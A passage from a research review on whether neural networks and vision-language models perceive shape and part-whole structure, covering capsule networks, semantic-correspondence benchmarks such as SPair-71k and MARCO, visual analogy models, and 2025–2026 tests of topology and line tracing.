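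Single training runs were not always reliable. One medium-sized network learned shape even though its simulated animal could not move towards or away from the object. When Pandey and colleagues repeated that condition ten times, four of the ten networks learned shape, compared with nine of ten when the animal could move freely. Convolutional networks learned shape in nearly every condition except the one with shuffled images, so a varied set of views matters less when the architecture already reflects the layout of an image.

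These controlled changes show that the sequence and variety of views affected what the transformers learned, but the views alone did not produce grouping by shape. Training also altered the images artificially, and without any of these alterations, networks trained on the head-camera videos still grouped objects by colour. Turning some images grey or changing their colours was enough to produce grouping by shape, whereas random crops, blurring and mirror images were not. We would expect this from availability, since unreliable colours leave shape as the better cue. The tests compared shape only with colour, so they don't show whether the networks used the arrangement of an object's parts.

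The multi-view networks that Bonnen and colleagues tested on three-dimensional shape matched people without special training for the test, and their responses predicted people's errors and reaction times. This makes learning from many views a promising explanation. But the networks also learned from information about the observer's movement, so comparing them with standard networks cannot isolate the effect of the views. To do that, the researchers would have to train otherwise identical networks without the sequences of views or the movement information.

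### Networks built around parts and wholes

Some researchers have tried to build the relation between parts and wholes into the network. The best-known attempt is the capsule network, which Sabour, Frosst and Hinton described in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017). A capsule is a small group of units that represents whether a part is present and properties such as its position and angle. The network multiplies each part's description by a learned matrix to predict the description of the whole. If the predictions from several parts agree, the network strengthens the connections from those parts to the whole.

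In principle, this suits Blank's letters well. A bar could predict one letter position if it is a brim and another if it is the top of a bowl, and the other strokes' predictions would match only one of these. Capsule networks did well on handwritten digits, including overlapping ones, but were less competitive on photographs. Comparing the predictions of many parts for many possible wholes also takes a lot of computation. Capsules never became a standard design for large vision systems, which mostly use convolutional networks or transformers.

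Hinton proposed a different design, called GLOM, in *How to Represent Part-Whole Hierarchies in a Neural Network* (2021). Each location in an image would have several lists of numbers, one for the small part there, one for the larger part that contains it, and so on up to the whole scene. Locations that belong to the same part would gradually come to have the same list at that level, forming an island of agreement. The brim and body of an *a* would then be two islands at one level and a single island at the next. Hinton presented GLOM as an idea, not a working system, so the paper contains no evidence that training would produce the right islands.

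## Can current networks match parts between different objects?

The best networks can find most corresponding points in photographs of two different cats or two different buses, but they do much worse on points and kinds of object that were missing from their training. In this task, called semantic correspondence, someone marks a point in one photograph, such as a horse's left front hoof, and the program has to find the equivalent point on another horse, which may differ in colour, size and pose. This is Blank's pointing task with photographs, except that the answer is a single point instead of a set of pixels.

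### Matching by the nearest feature vector

The basic method needs no training on matches. A pretrained network such as DINOv2 turns each patch of both photographs into a list of numbers, called a feature vector. The program takes the vector a at the marked point and compares it with every vector b in the other photograph by cosine similarity:

sim(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The program picks the patch with the highest similarity. For a photograph 840 pixels wide and high, DINOv2 produces a grid of 60 by 60 vectors, so the program chooses among 3,600 patches.

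The program compares single patches, but the method is not necessarily local, because self-attention allows the vector for a hoof to contain information about which leg the hoof belongs to.

The standard test, SPair-71k, consists of about 71,000 pairs made from 1,800 photographs in 18 categories, with corresponding points marked by people. The usual score is the percentage of correct keypoints. A prediction counts as correct if

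distance from the marked point < 0.1 × max(h, w)

where h and w are the height and width of the box around the object. On a dog 300 pixels wide and 200 high, the prediction can be almost 30 pixels off. If the dog's eyes are closer together than that, even a prediction exactly on the wrong eye counts as correct.

### From DINOv2 to MARCO

To match parts, researchers first used features from DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, and later features from the diffusion model Stable Diffusion. Neither DINOv2 nor Stable Diffusion was trained on marked matches, but their combined features scored 59.9% on SPair-71k, about the same as the 59.8% scored by CATs++, an earlier network trained on such matches.

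Most later methods add a small trained network to these features. *Telling Left from Right* (Zhang, Herrmann and colleagues, 2023) trained its network on the marked points. *Jamais Vu* (Mariotti, Du and colleagues, 2025) added depth estimates, and *Geometry Matters* (Jesslen, Dünkel and Kortylewski, 2026) replaced the marked points with matches derived from reconstructed three-dimensional shapes. *MARCO* (Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues, 2026) went back to using DINOv2 alone and got the highest score of the group.

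The table shows the percentage of correct keypoints. A point is ambiguous if the second photograph shows another point of the same kind, such as another paw. New points come from SPair-U, a set of extra points that Mariotti and colleagues marked on the SPair-71k test photographs. Small differences mean little because the studies used different methods to turn similarities into a final position.

| Method | Trained on marked points | All points | Ambiguous points | New points |
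|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | No | 53.9 | 42.0 | 54.9 |
| Stable Diffusion | No | 52.9 | 42.5 | 47.4 |
| DINOv2 with Stable Diffusion | No | 59.9 | 49.3 | 59.4 |
| Jesslen and colleagues | No | 73.0 | 70.8 | 67.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | 82.9 | 77.4 | 56.9 |
| Mariotti and colleagues | Yes | 82.9 | – | 62.4 |
| Cuttano and colleagues (MARCO) | Yes | 87.2 | – | 67.5 |

### Confusing left with right

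A cat's two front paws look the same, so a program can tell them apart only by their place in the whole animal. The program also needs information about which way the cat is facing, because the left paw is on the right of the picture when the cat faces the camera and on the left when it faces away. Ambiguous points like these make up about 60% of the points in SPair-71k, so this problem has a large effect on the overall score.

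Zhang and colleagues tested whether the features contain information about which way an animal is facing. They compared 100 photographs of cats with generated pictures of cats in known poses and chose the pose whose feature vectors were closest overall. With DINOv2, this method told left-facing cats from right-facing cats only 63.8% of the time, against 50% for guessing, although it never confused front with back. With Stable Diffusion, it told left from right 95.7% of the time. Yet Stable Diffusion's features matched only 42.5% of ambiguous points correctly. The full set of vectors was usually enough to identify the pose, but the closest match for a given paw's vector often belonged to the wrong paw.

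One remedy uses this information without any training. The program mirrors the first photograph, checks whether the original or the mirrored version is closer to the second photograph, and matches from the closer one. This raised the combined features' score on ambiguous points from 49.3% to 56.8%. But a left paw looks like a right paw in a mirror, so the program also needs data on which point is the partner of the marked one, and a pure pointing task doesn't provide it.

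The other remedy is to train a small network that adjusts the vectors. Zhang and colleagues had it predict a weighted average of all positions v in the second photograph:

predicted position = Σ wᵥ v, with wᵥ = exp(sᵥ) / Σ exp(s)

Here sᵥ is the similarity between the marked point and position v. If the wrong paw is very similar to the marked one, it pulls the average away from the correct position, so training reduces that similarity. On ambiguous points, this change raised the score from 67.6% to 71.9%. Training on mirrored photographs with the left and right labels exchanged, along with several smaller changes, raised it to 77.4%.

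Jesslen and colleagues made further progress without marked points. They used one pretrained model to reconstruct each object's shape from its photograph and another to describe the parts of that shape. They kept only the matches that were close together on the reconstructed surfaces and trained a small network on them. Their score on ambiguous points was only 2.2 percentage points below their overall score, compared with 5.5 for Zhang and colleagues. The gains over the best earlier method without human annotations were largest for rigid objects, such as buses (10.8 points) and cars (6.9). Results for animals did not improve, perhaps because their shape changes as they move.

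Other recent systems still confuse left and right parts. *Diffusion Trajectory Modeling for Semantic Correspondence* (2026) reports that its features for left and right eyes or ears are still very similar, and leaves the problem to future work. *Déjà Vu* (2026) reduces the errors of three existing methods by checking whether a match leads back to the starting point. This check cannot catch every confusion, because a program that matches the left eye to the right eye in one direction and the right eye to the left in the other still returns to where it started.

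### Position as a shortcut

Many pairs of photographs show objects in similar poses, so a program can often choose the correct side without information about the animal's direction. In *When Position Favors the Wrong Part*, Wang (2026) tested whether networks depend on this. For 28,978 marked points, Wang compared the similarity of the correct part with that of its mirror partner. A rule that chose whichever part was closer in horizontal position within the box around the object was right 70.3% of the time. DINOv2's vectors were right only 58.6% of the time, even though DINOv2 solves most of the visual anagrams.

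The next table divides the points by whether the correct part or its partner lay on the same side of the box as the marked point. The middle column combines several of Wang's totals. DINOv3 is the successor to DINOv2.

| Network | Correct when position favours the right answer (%) | Correct when position favours the wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 70 | 34 |
| DINOv3 | 79 | 36 |
| Supervised network of Zhang and colleagues | 95 | 82 |
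| MARCO | 95 | 85 |

When position was misleading, DINOv2 and DINOv3 did worse than guessing. Their features seem to allow the same kind of shortcut that Blank suspected in his networks trained on letters in fixed positions. The two networks trained on marked points depended on position much less but still lost 10 to 13 percentage points.

Wang also split each vector into a part that stays the same when the photograph is mirrored and a part that reverses. The unchanging part cannot tell left from right on average, for much the same reason that small windows cannot. Mirroring a photograph makes the animal's left eye look like its right, but matching with the unchanging part still selects the same eye, so the match must be wrong in one of the two versions. In the experiments, it was right almost exactly half the time.

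The answer can come only from the reversing part, but that part may just record position. In DINOv2, it was right 70.7% of the time overall but only 3.0% of the time when five measures of position all favoured the wrong part. In MARCO, it was right 89.7% of the time in those cases.

Most of this ability comes from a small upsampling network that MARCO uses to produce a finer grid of vectors. With misleading positions, matching with MARCO's vectors gave the correct side 36.1% of the time before this step and 84.6% after it. The finer grid was not the reason, because averaging the new vectors back to the original grid hardly changed the result. The upsampling network combines only a few neighbouring patches, so the earlier vectors must already have contained information about the side, even though comparing them directly did not reveal it. But those vectors came from a version of DINOv2 that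 Cuttano and colleagues had adjusted during training, so the result does not show that ordinary DINOv2 contains the same information.

MARCO still confuses mirror partners, but much less often than DINOv2 does. When the partner was visible, MARCO chose it 5.0% of the time and DINOv2 23.4%. MARCO also makes fewer errors of other kinds, so these swaps still account for about a quarter of its mistakes, compared with a third of DINOv2's.

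### Points and objects missing from the training data

A network can score highly on SPair-71k without learning to match parts between objects, because the test uses new photographs but the same kinds of point as the training set, such as eyes, ears and hooves. The network could learn to recognise each kind separately and pair points of the same kind, without otherwise comparing the two photographs. Similarly, Analogator only had to register whether the marked part was a brim or a body.

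Mariotti and colleagues marked new points to test this, including extra joints on animals' limbs and the windshields of vehicles. The supervised network of Zhang and colleagues fell to 56.9% on these points, below the 59.4% that the combined features reached without any training on matches. Supervised networks tended to choose a nearby training point instead of the new one. Some of the new points are rather artificial, such as those on bottles and televisions, which lie halfway between existing points on the outline. But the ranking of the methods also changed when the researchers tested them on other collections of photographs.

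Cuttano and colleagues found an even larger drop when they trained MARCO only on the marked points. It scored 85.6% on SPair-71k but 41.8% on the new points, while unmodified DINOv2 scored 54.9% on them. They solved much of the problem by having the network generate additional matches during training:

1. The program finds pairs of patches in two photographs that are each other's nearest match.
2. It connects these patches into triangles and uses the triangles to estimate where every point in between should go.
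3. It groups neighbouring points that move in a similar way from one photograph to the other.
4. It keeps a group only if it contains a marked point and moves that point to the correct place.

The last step removes many confusions between left and right, which arise because a whole wing can move smoothly to the wrong side of an aeroplane. Training on the remaining matches raised the score on new points to 67.5% and slightly raised the score on SPair-71k.

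MARCO's advantage shrinks on unfamiliar kinds of objects. It found 42.3% of points on the bodies of animals that were missing from its training and 60.4% on furniture, while DINOv2 found 36.1% and 44.2%. People can often point to the corresponding part of an object they have never seen, so these scores measure a network's ability to make analogies better than the 87.2% on familiar categories does.

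### Analogies between car parts

Psychologists have studied a similar task by asking people to complete analogies. In *Two Computational Approaches to Visual Analogy*, Ichien, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed people a car and a picture of one region of it, such as the door and window. People then saw a different type of car and chose, from four pictures, the one that showed the same region of the new car. The wrong answers showed a different region of the new car, the same region of the first car, or a different region of the first car.

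The researchers varied whether the cars faced the same way, whether the region was a natural part or a piece that cut across parts, and whether the region was visible in the picture of the whole car. Each of the 79 participants attempted 32 of the 128 problems, with no practice on cars. They were right 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They did better when the cars faced the same way (65% against 56%), when the region was a natural part (64% against 58%) and when it was visible (63% against 59%).

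Ichien and colleagues compared people with two networks that learned the task directly from 27,000 car analogies. A Siamese network, which processes each pair of pictures in the same way and compares the results, scored 38%. A relation network, which learns to judge whether two pairs are related in the same way, scored 56%. A third model never trained on analogies. It used a network trained on 30,000 labeled pictures to assign each pixel to a part of the car, and then described each picture by a vector f containing the share of pixels in each of 13 parts and the probable type of car. If A is the first car, B its region and C the second car, the model chose the picture D with the highest value of

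cos(f(B) − f(A), f(D) − f(C))

This part-based model scored 61%, the same as people, and was the only model that all three changes affected in the same direction as people. Its scores on the eight types of problem typically differed from human scores by 7 percentage points, compared with 17 for the Siamese network and 23 for the relation network. Ichien and colleagues concluded that humans solve analogies by comparing structured representations, and that training on huge numbers of similar problems is unlikely to produce human-like reasoning.

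The comparison does not isolate the effect of structure, because the part-based model learned from a label for every pixel and the other two did not. The researchers also chose the part-based model's input image size partly by how well it did on these same analogy problems, which gives it an advantage.

The part-based model does not match the arrangement of parts. It uses a list of how many pixels belong to each part, which would stay the same if a car's wheels were on its roof. Any information about arrangement has to come from the network that labels the pixels, which can use a large region of the picture to tell, say, the left side of a car from the right. The result therefore supports learning to identify parts before comparing them, but it is little evidence on whether a model needs explicit relations between parts.

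### Matching parts and relations together

*Zero-shot visual reasoning through probabilistic analogical mapping* (Webb, Fu and colleagues, 2022) presents VisiPAM, a model that does use explicit relations. It represents an object as a graph, where each node is a part and each connection describes where one part lies relative to another. For photographs, the description of each part comes from iBOT, a vision transformer trained without labels.

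The model looks for the mapping M between two objects that gives the highest value of

α · (1/N) Σ Mᵢₖ sim(oᵢ, o′ₖ) + (1 − α) · (1/(N(N − 1))) Σ MᵢₖMⱼₗ sim(rᵢⱼ, r′ₖₗ)

with a preference for matching each part to only one other part. N is the number of parts, o describes a part, r describes the relation between two parts, and Mᵢₖ is the strength of the match between part i of the first object and part k of the second. The first sum rewards matches between parts that look alike. The second rewards matching i with k and j with l if i lies relative to j as k lies relative to l. The number α sets the balance between the two. Ten parts allow about 3.6 million one-to-one mappings, so the program improves an approximate mapping step by step instead of trying them all.

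In the tests with photographs, the model received the positions of the parts in both pictures and had to pair them up. This is easier than searching a whole photograph, so the results are not comparable with those on SPair-71k.

| Percentage of parts matched correctly | Two animals of the same kind | Two vehicles of the same kind | Cat to horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts and relations | 63.2 | 69.5 | 67.9 |
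| Parts only | 55.5 | 61.6 | 62.3 |
| Relations only | 47.8 | 63.7 | 51.5 |
| Guessing | 10 | 26 | 20 |

An earlier network trained on 37,330 such problems matched 46.6% of the parts in animals of the same kind, 16.6 percentage points less than visiPAM, which had no training on the task. With only its descriptions of the parts, visiPAM was already 8.9 points ahead, and adding relations contributed the other 7.7. Much of the improvement was therefore probably due to better pretrained features.

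Webb and colleagues also compared visiPAM with people on three-dimensional objects. Participants saw markers on one object, such as a chair, and placed the same markers on another, such as a horse. The researchers measured how far each placement was from the average human placement.

| Average distance in pixels | Both animals or both man-made | One animal and one man-made object |
|---|---|---|
| People | 8.05 | 32.08 |
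| VisiPAM | 18.71 | 38.06 |

VisiPAM's answers were more than twice as far from the average human answer as people's were when the objects were similar, but only 19% farther when they were very different. This is impressive because VisiPAM had never trained on animals. The 19% figure is hard to interpret, however, because people disagreed. Some matched the back of a chair to a horse's head, and others matched it to the horse's back. The average of these answers may lie at a point nobody chose, so a model can be close to it without giving a sensible answer.

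### Do networks need explicit relations?

Adding explicit relations to the same features raised visiPAM's accuracy by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points, which is the better evidence that they help. MARCO shows that they are not necessary for matching familiar objects, because it compares one vector with another and has no separate step for relations. After training on animal photographs, it also found 83.4% of corresponding points between animals from different families. Its vectors may already contain the relations that visiPAM adds separately.

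Explicit relations alone do not solve the problem of left and right either. Webb and colleagues found that visiPAM often confused a horse's left and right feet. In a side view, the two front feet are close together, so swapping them hardly changes their positions relative to the other parts. If the second horse faces the other way, all the horizontal relations are also reversed. A model needs relations defined by the object itself, such as which side is the horse's left, and these are hard to recover from a flat picture. VisiPAM did worst on aeroplanes (42.5%), which appear from many angles. Jesslen and colleagues used three-dimensional shape to reduce such confusions, but only during training, and their final network compares vectors as MARCO does.

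Relations should matter most when corresponding parts look nothing alike. For example, the Earth's crust, mantle and core correspond to a peach's skin, flesh and stone because of the order in which the layers enclose one another, not because of their colour or texture. A vector that describes the appearance of a peach stone would be of little help in finding the Earth's core. VisiPAM's relations would not be enough either, because they describe the positions of the parts' centres, and the layers of a sphere all have the same centre. Someone would have to build in a relation for enclosure or find a way for the model to learn one.

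## Do vision-language models perceive global structure?

The best vision-language models of 2026 can work out much of the global structure of a picture, but they still make far more mistakes than people on several tests, and their highest scores often depend on running code. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text, so a researcher can ask it which shape encloses another or where a line leads. In mid-2025, leading models did little better than guessing on many questions of this kind. Models have improved so quickly since then that those scores are now mostly out of date.

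### How an image reaches the language model

Most vision-language models have three components. An encoder, usually a vision transformer, cuts the image into patches and turns them into feature vectors. A small projection network converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes them with the question and generates an answer.

*TopoPerception* (Zhou, Zheng and Zhao, 2025) describes several points at which this process can lose information about arrangement. Many encoders need square images of a fixed size, so the program has to resize or pad the picture, and shrinking it can close a thin gap between two lines. Some systems discard feature vectors to save computation. Training an encoder to match captions also favours the features that captions mention, and few captions describe where each of two crossing lines leads. Finally, the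 projection may not convert spatial information into a form the language model can use.

The encoder sometimes preserves the arrangement. SigLIP, which learned from captions, came close to human accuracy on visual anagrams. But telling a wolf from an elephant requires much less exact detail than following a thin line through a tangle.

### Pictures that differ only in topology

Topology is the study of properties that survive stretching and bending, such as how many holes a figure has and whether it is connected. Minsky and Papert's diameter-limited perceptrons cannot determine whether a figure is connected. Zhou and colleagues used topological properties to test whether vision-language models retain the global structure of an image.

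Their program starts with a grid of n by n points and links them at random into a maze-like tree. Each point is a block of three by three pixels, and the whole image is 4n + 1 pixels wide. At the easiest level, n is 7 and the image is only 29 pixels wide. The images fall into three classes that differ in topology, with 100 images per class at each level of difficulty. Every image comes with the same question and the same five possible answers, of which three correspond to the classes and two are always wrong.

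This design gives two chance levels. A model that picks evenly among all five answers is right 20% of the time, while one that avoids the two wrong answers is right 33.3% of the time. More generally, if a model ignores the image and picks one of the two wrong answers a fraction d of the time, then

expected accuracy = (1 − d) / 3

The last column of the table gives, based on this formula, how often each model would have to pick a wrong answer to get its score without using the image.

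| Model | Accuracy at the easiest level (%) | Implied share of always-wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.7 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.0 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24.3 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 34 |
| o4-mini | 19.7 | 41 |
| o3 | 12.0 | 64 |

Zhou and colleagues found that each model gave nearly the same distribution of answers for all three classes. This is better evidence that the images had almost no influence on the answers than the scores are. They also found that the more powerful model in each family scored lower, and suggested that reasoning in words may interfere with perception. Response bias is a simpler explanation. o3 strongly favoured one of the answers that were always wrong, which is enough to put it below both chance levels even if its vision was no worse than the other models'.

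The main conclusion, that the models have a "profound inability to perceive global visual features", is also open to doubt. The images look nothing like photographs, so the models may have failed for lack of practice with such images. Zhou and colleagues replied that artificial images prevent a model from relying on memory, much as intelligence tests use abstract patterns to reduce the advantage of prior knowledge. This is a good reason to use them, but some practice might still have been enough for the models to solve the task.

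Resolution is a more serious problem. Zhou and colleagues don't mention enlarging the images, and at their original size four patches of 16 by 16 pixels would cover a whole picture. A gap one pixel wide can decide whether two regions connect, and a model that loses this pixel will give the wrong answer even if it combines distant regions perfectly. Testing the same pictures at ten times the size would help distinguish lost detail from a failure to combine distant regions.

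### Comparing objects and following wires

Other tests from 2025 used larger, simpler drawings and still found serious weaknesses. Berman and Deng (2025), in *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*, tested whether models could combine evidence from distant parts of an image. Their object task comes closest to Blank's problem. It shows an object made of two to six simple shapes, then a second picture in which the whole object has moved, turned or changed size. In half the pairs, one shape has also moved relative to the others. The model has to decide whether the object is still the same, which it can't do just by recognising the individual shapes.

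No model did significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing, while the one person who tried the task got everything right. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini improved by 12 to 17 percentage points when the shapes didn't have to touch, and by a similar amount when the object stayed exactly where it was. So they could compare some arrangements, but they still scored more than 25 points below the human score.

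In a second task, models had to follow a wire from a numbered port to one of several components. Guessing would be right about 14% of the time. When all the wires had the same colour, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached only 27%. Almost every model did better when each wire had its own colour, because it could then match the colours at the two ends without following the wire. A single human evaluator scored 99.5%, but on a version with five colours, so that score isn't directly comparable with the 27%.

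Berman and Deng also tested whether the models were following the wires at all. If they were, each crossing should make a mistake more likely, especially when the wires have the same colour. The researchers estimated a coefficient β, such that each extra crossing multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^β. For o4-mini, β was −0.72 with wires of one colour, so each extra crossing roughly halved the odds. With unique colours it was −0.05, which is not significantly different from zero. One would expect this pattern from a model that follows wires badly and uses colour when it can. Most of the weaker models showed no clear effect of crossings. Berman and Deng considered the evidence inconclusive even for the best models, because those models' accuracy was so low.

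The third task was a treasure hunt in which the label on each shape names the next shape to find. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini scored clearly above the 9% expected from guessing. After choosing a wrong shape, about 30% of labels name a shape that isn't in the picture, which would alert a person to the mistake, but the models did not go back and correct themselves.

### BabyVision and the rise in scores

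*Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on 388 questions of 22 types, based partly on textbooks and tests for children under 12. In January 2026, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, still scored only 49.7%, while sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%. On a smaller set of 20 questions, Gemini did better than three-year-olds but about 20 points worse than six-year-olds.

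Several types of question require a model to trace a line or work out how parts fit together. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of them.

| Question type | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines observation | 100 | 83.3 | 55.6 |
| Metro map | 91.7 | 58.3 | 41.7 |
| Maze | 95.0 | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| Connect the lines | 89.5 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Views of a three-dimensional structure | 93.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
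| All 388 questions | 94.1 | 49.7 | 34.4 |

The scores for single types are rough. Judging by the percentages, each of the four line-tracing types has between 9 and 20 questions, so one answer can change a score by five points or more. The errors are still informative. In one puzzle, winding lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini 3 Pro Preview matched the cup to the apple core's bin and the apple core to the cup's, apparently because it switched lines at a crossing.

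Scores rose sharply within months. Kimi (2026), the developer of Kimi K3, published results for models that could run Python code while answering. The Qwen3.8-27B model card gives results with and without a code interpreter.

| Model | BabyVision without code (%) | BabyVision with code (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.6 | – | Qwen |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9 | – | Qwen |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 64.7 | 70.4 | Qwen |
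| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7 | 85.6 | Qwen |
| Kimi K3 | – | 85.7 | Kimi |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 88.9 | Kimi |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 90.5 | Kimi |

Claude Fable 5 came within four points of the adults when it used code. Code accounts for only part of the progress, since Qwen's 27-billion-parameter model improved from 28.9% to 65.7% between versions without it. That gain may come from better vision or from practice on similar puzzles. Chen and colleagues released their questions publicly and built 1,400 training examples in the same way, so later developers could see how to make more like them.

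### Perceiving structure and computing it

Qwen3.8-27B gained 20 points from using code, so a high score need not mean that the encoder's vectors contain the answer in a usable form. With code, a model can crop and enlarge part of an image before examining it again. It can also have a program do the hard part. To solve a maze, for example, a short program can mark the starting square, then keep marking open squares next to marked ones until it reaches the exit or has no squares left to mark.

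On ZeroBench, another collection of difficult visual questions, Kimi found that using Python raised Claude Fable 5's score from 23% to 46% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 17% to 35%, counting a question as solved if any of five attempts was right. Such large gains suggest that the models could not extract everything they needed from the original image.

Using code is still a legitimate way to solve these problems. People don't solve mazes at a glance either, and often trace the route with a finger. Using code only affects what we can infer from the score. Any method is fine if the goal is a correct answer, but researchers who want to know what the encoder represents have to exclude code and cropping.

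Even without code, the results depend on both the encoder and the language model's reasoning, so they don't measure perception alone. Zhou and colleagues let the models write out their reasoning. Chen and colleagues asked them to think before answering and, like Berman and Deng, used the highest reasoning setting where there was a choice. A language model that reasons in words can draw on the image's feature vectors again at every step, but it can't recover detail the encoder has lost.

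### Failures of seeing and failures of knowing

A wrong answer may come from misreading the image or from a problem later on. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, developed a way to separate the two for factual questions, such as where the insect in a photograph is native to. For each question that a model got wrong, they checked two things:

1. Does the model recognise the subject? It has to answer yes when asked whether the insect is the correct species, and no for three other species.
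2. If so, does it answer the original question correctly once the question names the species?

A model that fails the first check has a recognition problem. A model that passes only the first does not appear to have learned the fact, and one that passes both has learned it but did not retrieve it when given the picture.

The researchers tested four open-weight models on about 7,000 questions. On plants and animals, missing facts accounted for 51% to 64% of all questions, depending on the model, and recognition failures for 6% to 26%. In another 13% to 21%, the model answered correctly only when the question named the species. Missing facts were less common, at about 37%, on famous people, buildings, logos and paintings.

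These percentages don't measure how well models perceive global structure, because a model can often recognise an insect from its markings. The test also leaves out questions that a model could answer without the picture, which lowers the success rate. But the method would work well for Blank's letters. If a model marks the wrong strokes as the brim, a researcher could describe every stroke and junction in words and ask again. A correct answer would suggest that the model had misread the picture. Another wrong answer would suggest that it could not apply the idea of a brim even to an accurate description.

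### What newer models can do

By September 2026, one model could solve many problems that depend on topology. For *MindTopo*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated 300 problems, half easy and half hard, for each of 13 tasks. Eight tasks involve answering a question about one or more pictures, and the other five require a series of actions, such as rotating pipes until they all connect. The table shows results for six of the eight question tasks.

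| Task | GPT-6 Astra (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which marked points in a flat maze can be reached | 70.7 | 33.0 | 4.3 |
| Which pieces form a separable part of a piece of furniture | 71.0 | 36.0 | 20.0 |
| The order of beads on a twisted string | 53.3 | 18.7 | 7.1 |
| Which animals are inside a fence | 35.3 | 31.3 | 5.5 |
| How many holes go through an object | 33.3 | 26.3 | 6.7 |
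| Whether loops are knotted or linked | 62.0 | 25.3 | 14.0 |
| Average of all eight question tasks | 59.5 | 24.3 | 7.9 |

On the easy problems, GPT-6 Astra averaged 76.3% on the question tasks, compared with 94.2% for people. It matched people on flat mazes but was far behind on beads, fences and holes. Zhou and colleagues had objected to maze tests because finding one route is enough to show that two points connect. This objection is weaker here because the model must find every reachable point and no others. The maze result is good evidence that the 2025 failures did not reflect a fixed limit of vision-language models.

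Models are still clearly weak at judging enclosure, which matters for letters because the bowl of an *a* is a stroke that encloses a space. Overall strength was also a poor guide to how well a model judged enclosure. Claude Haiku 5.5 averaged only 19.9% on the question tasks but had the best score on the fence problems, at 42.3%. *CurveBench* (2026) also reports that current models have trouble working out which closed curves contain which others, especially in complex pictures.

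These averages depend heavily on the difficulty of the pictures. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 24.3% on the main collection but 73.4% on the question tasks in a separate collection, which Ge and colleagues generated using the same kinds of task. Some wrong answers have little to do with vision. In a sample of errors on the question tasks, misreading the picture caused 59% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors, but InternVL3.5 most often failed to follow the instructions (46%), usually because its response ended before it gave an answer.

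Models do much worse than people on ordinary scenes too. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) describes 522 questions about what a picture or video implies. People scored 93.1%, GPT-6 Astra 53.6% and Claude Fable 5.1 40.8%. One question is which side of the frame a traveller in a painting entered from, and answering it requires following the path back to the bottom edge. Many other questions depend on knowledge of machines or social roles, so the overall score only partly measures spatial perception. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which may do better.

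Intermediate pictures help some models. Ge and colleagues paired GPT-5.6 Luna with an image generator that drew the predicted next state at each step. Luna's score on flat mazes rose from 22% to 62%, but the smaller GPT-5.4 mini did slightly worse with the same help. Image generators are also unreliable at producing the solution themselves. Chen and colleagues asked three of them to draw routes through 18 mazes, and none drew a correct route.

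Ge and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, on the easy problems. Its accuracy rose from 11% to 80% on knots and from 9% to 58% on fences, but only from 9% to 14% at best on flat mazes. They attribute the difference to visual patterns that recur across knot and fence problems, such as the crossings of a rope, whereas a maze requires the model to trace connections across the whole picture. The training rewarded only correct answers and did not use the intermediate drawings that had made mazes learnable for Lotfi and colleagues' networks.
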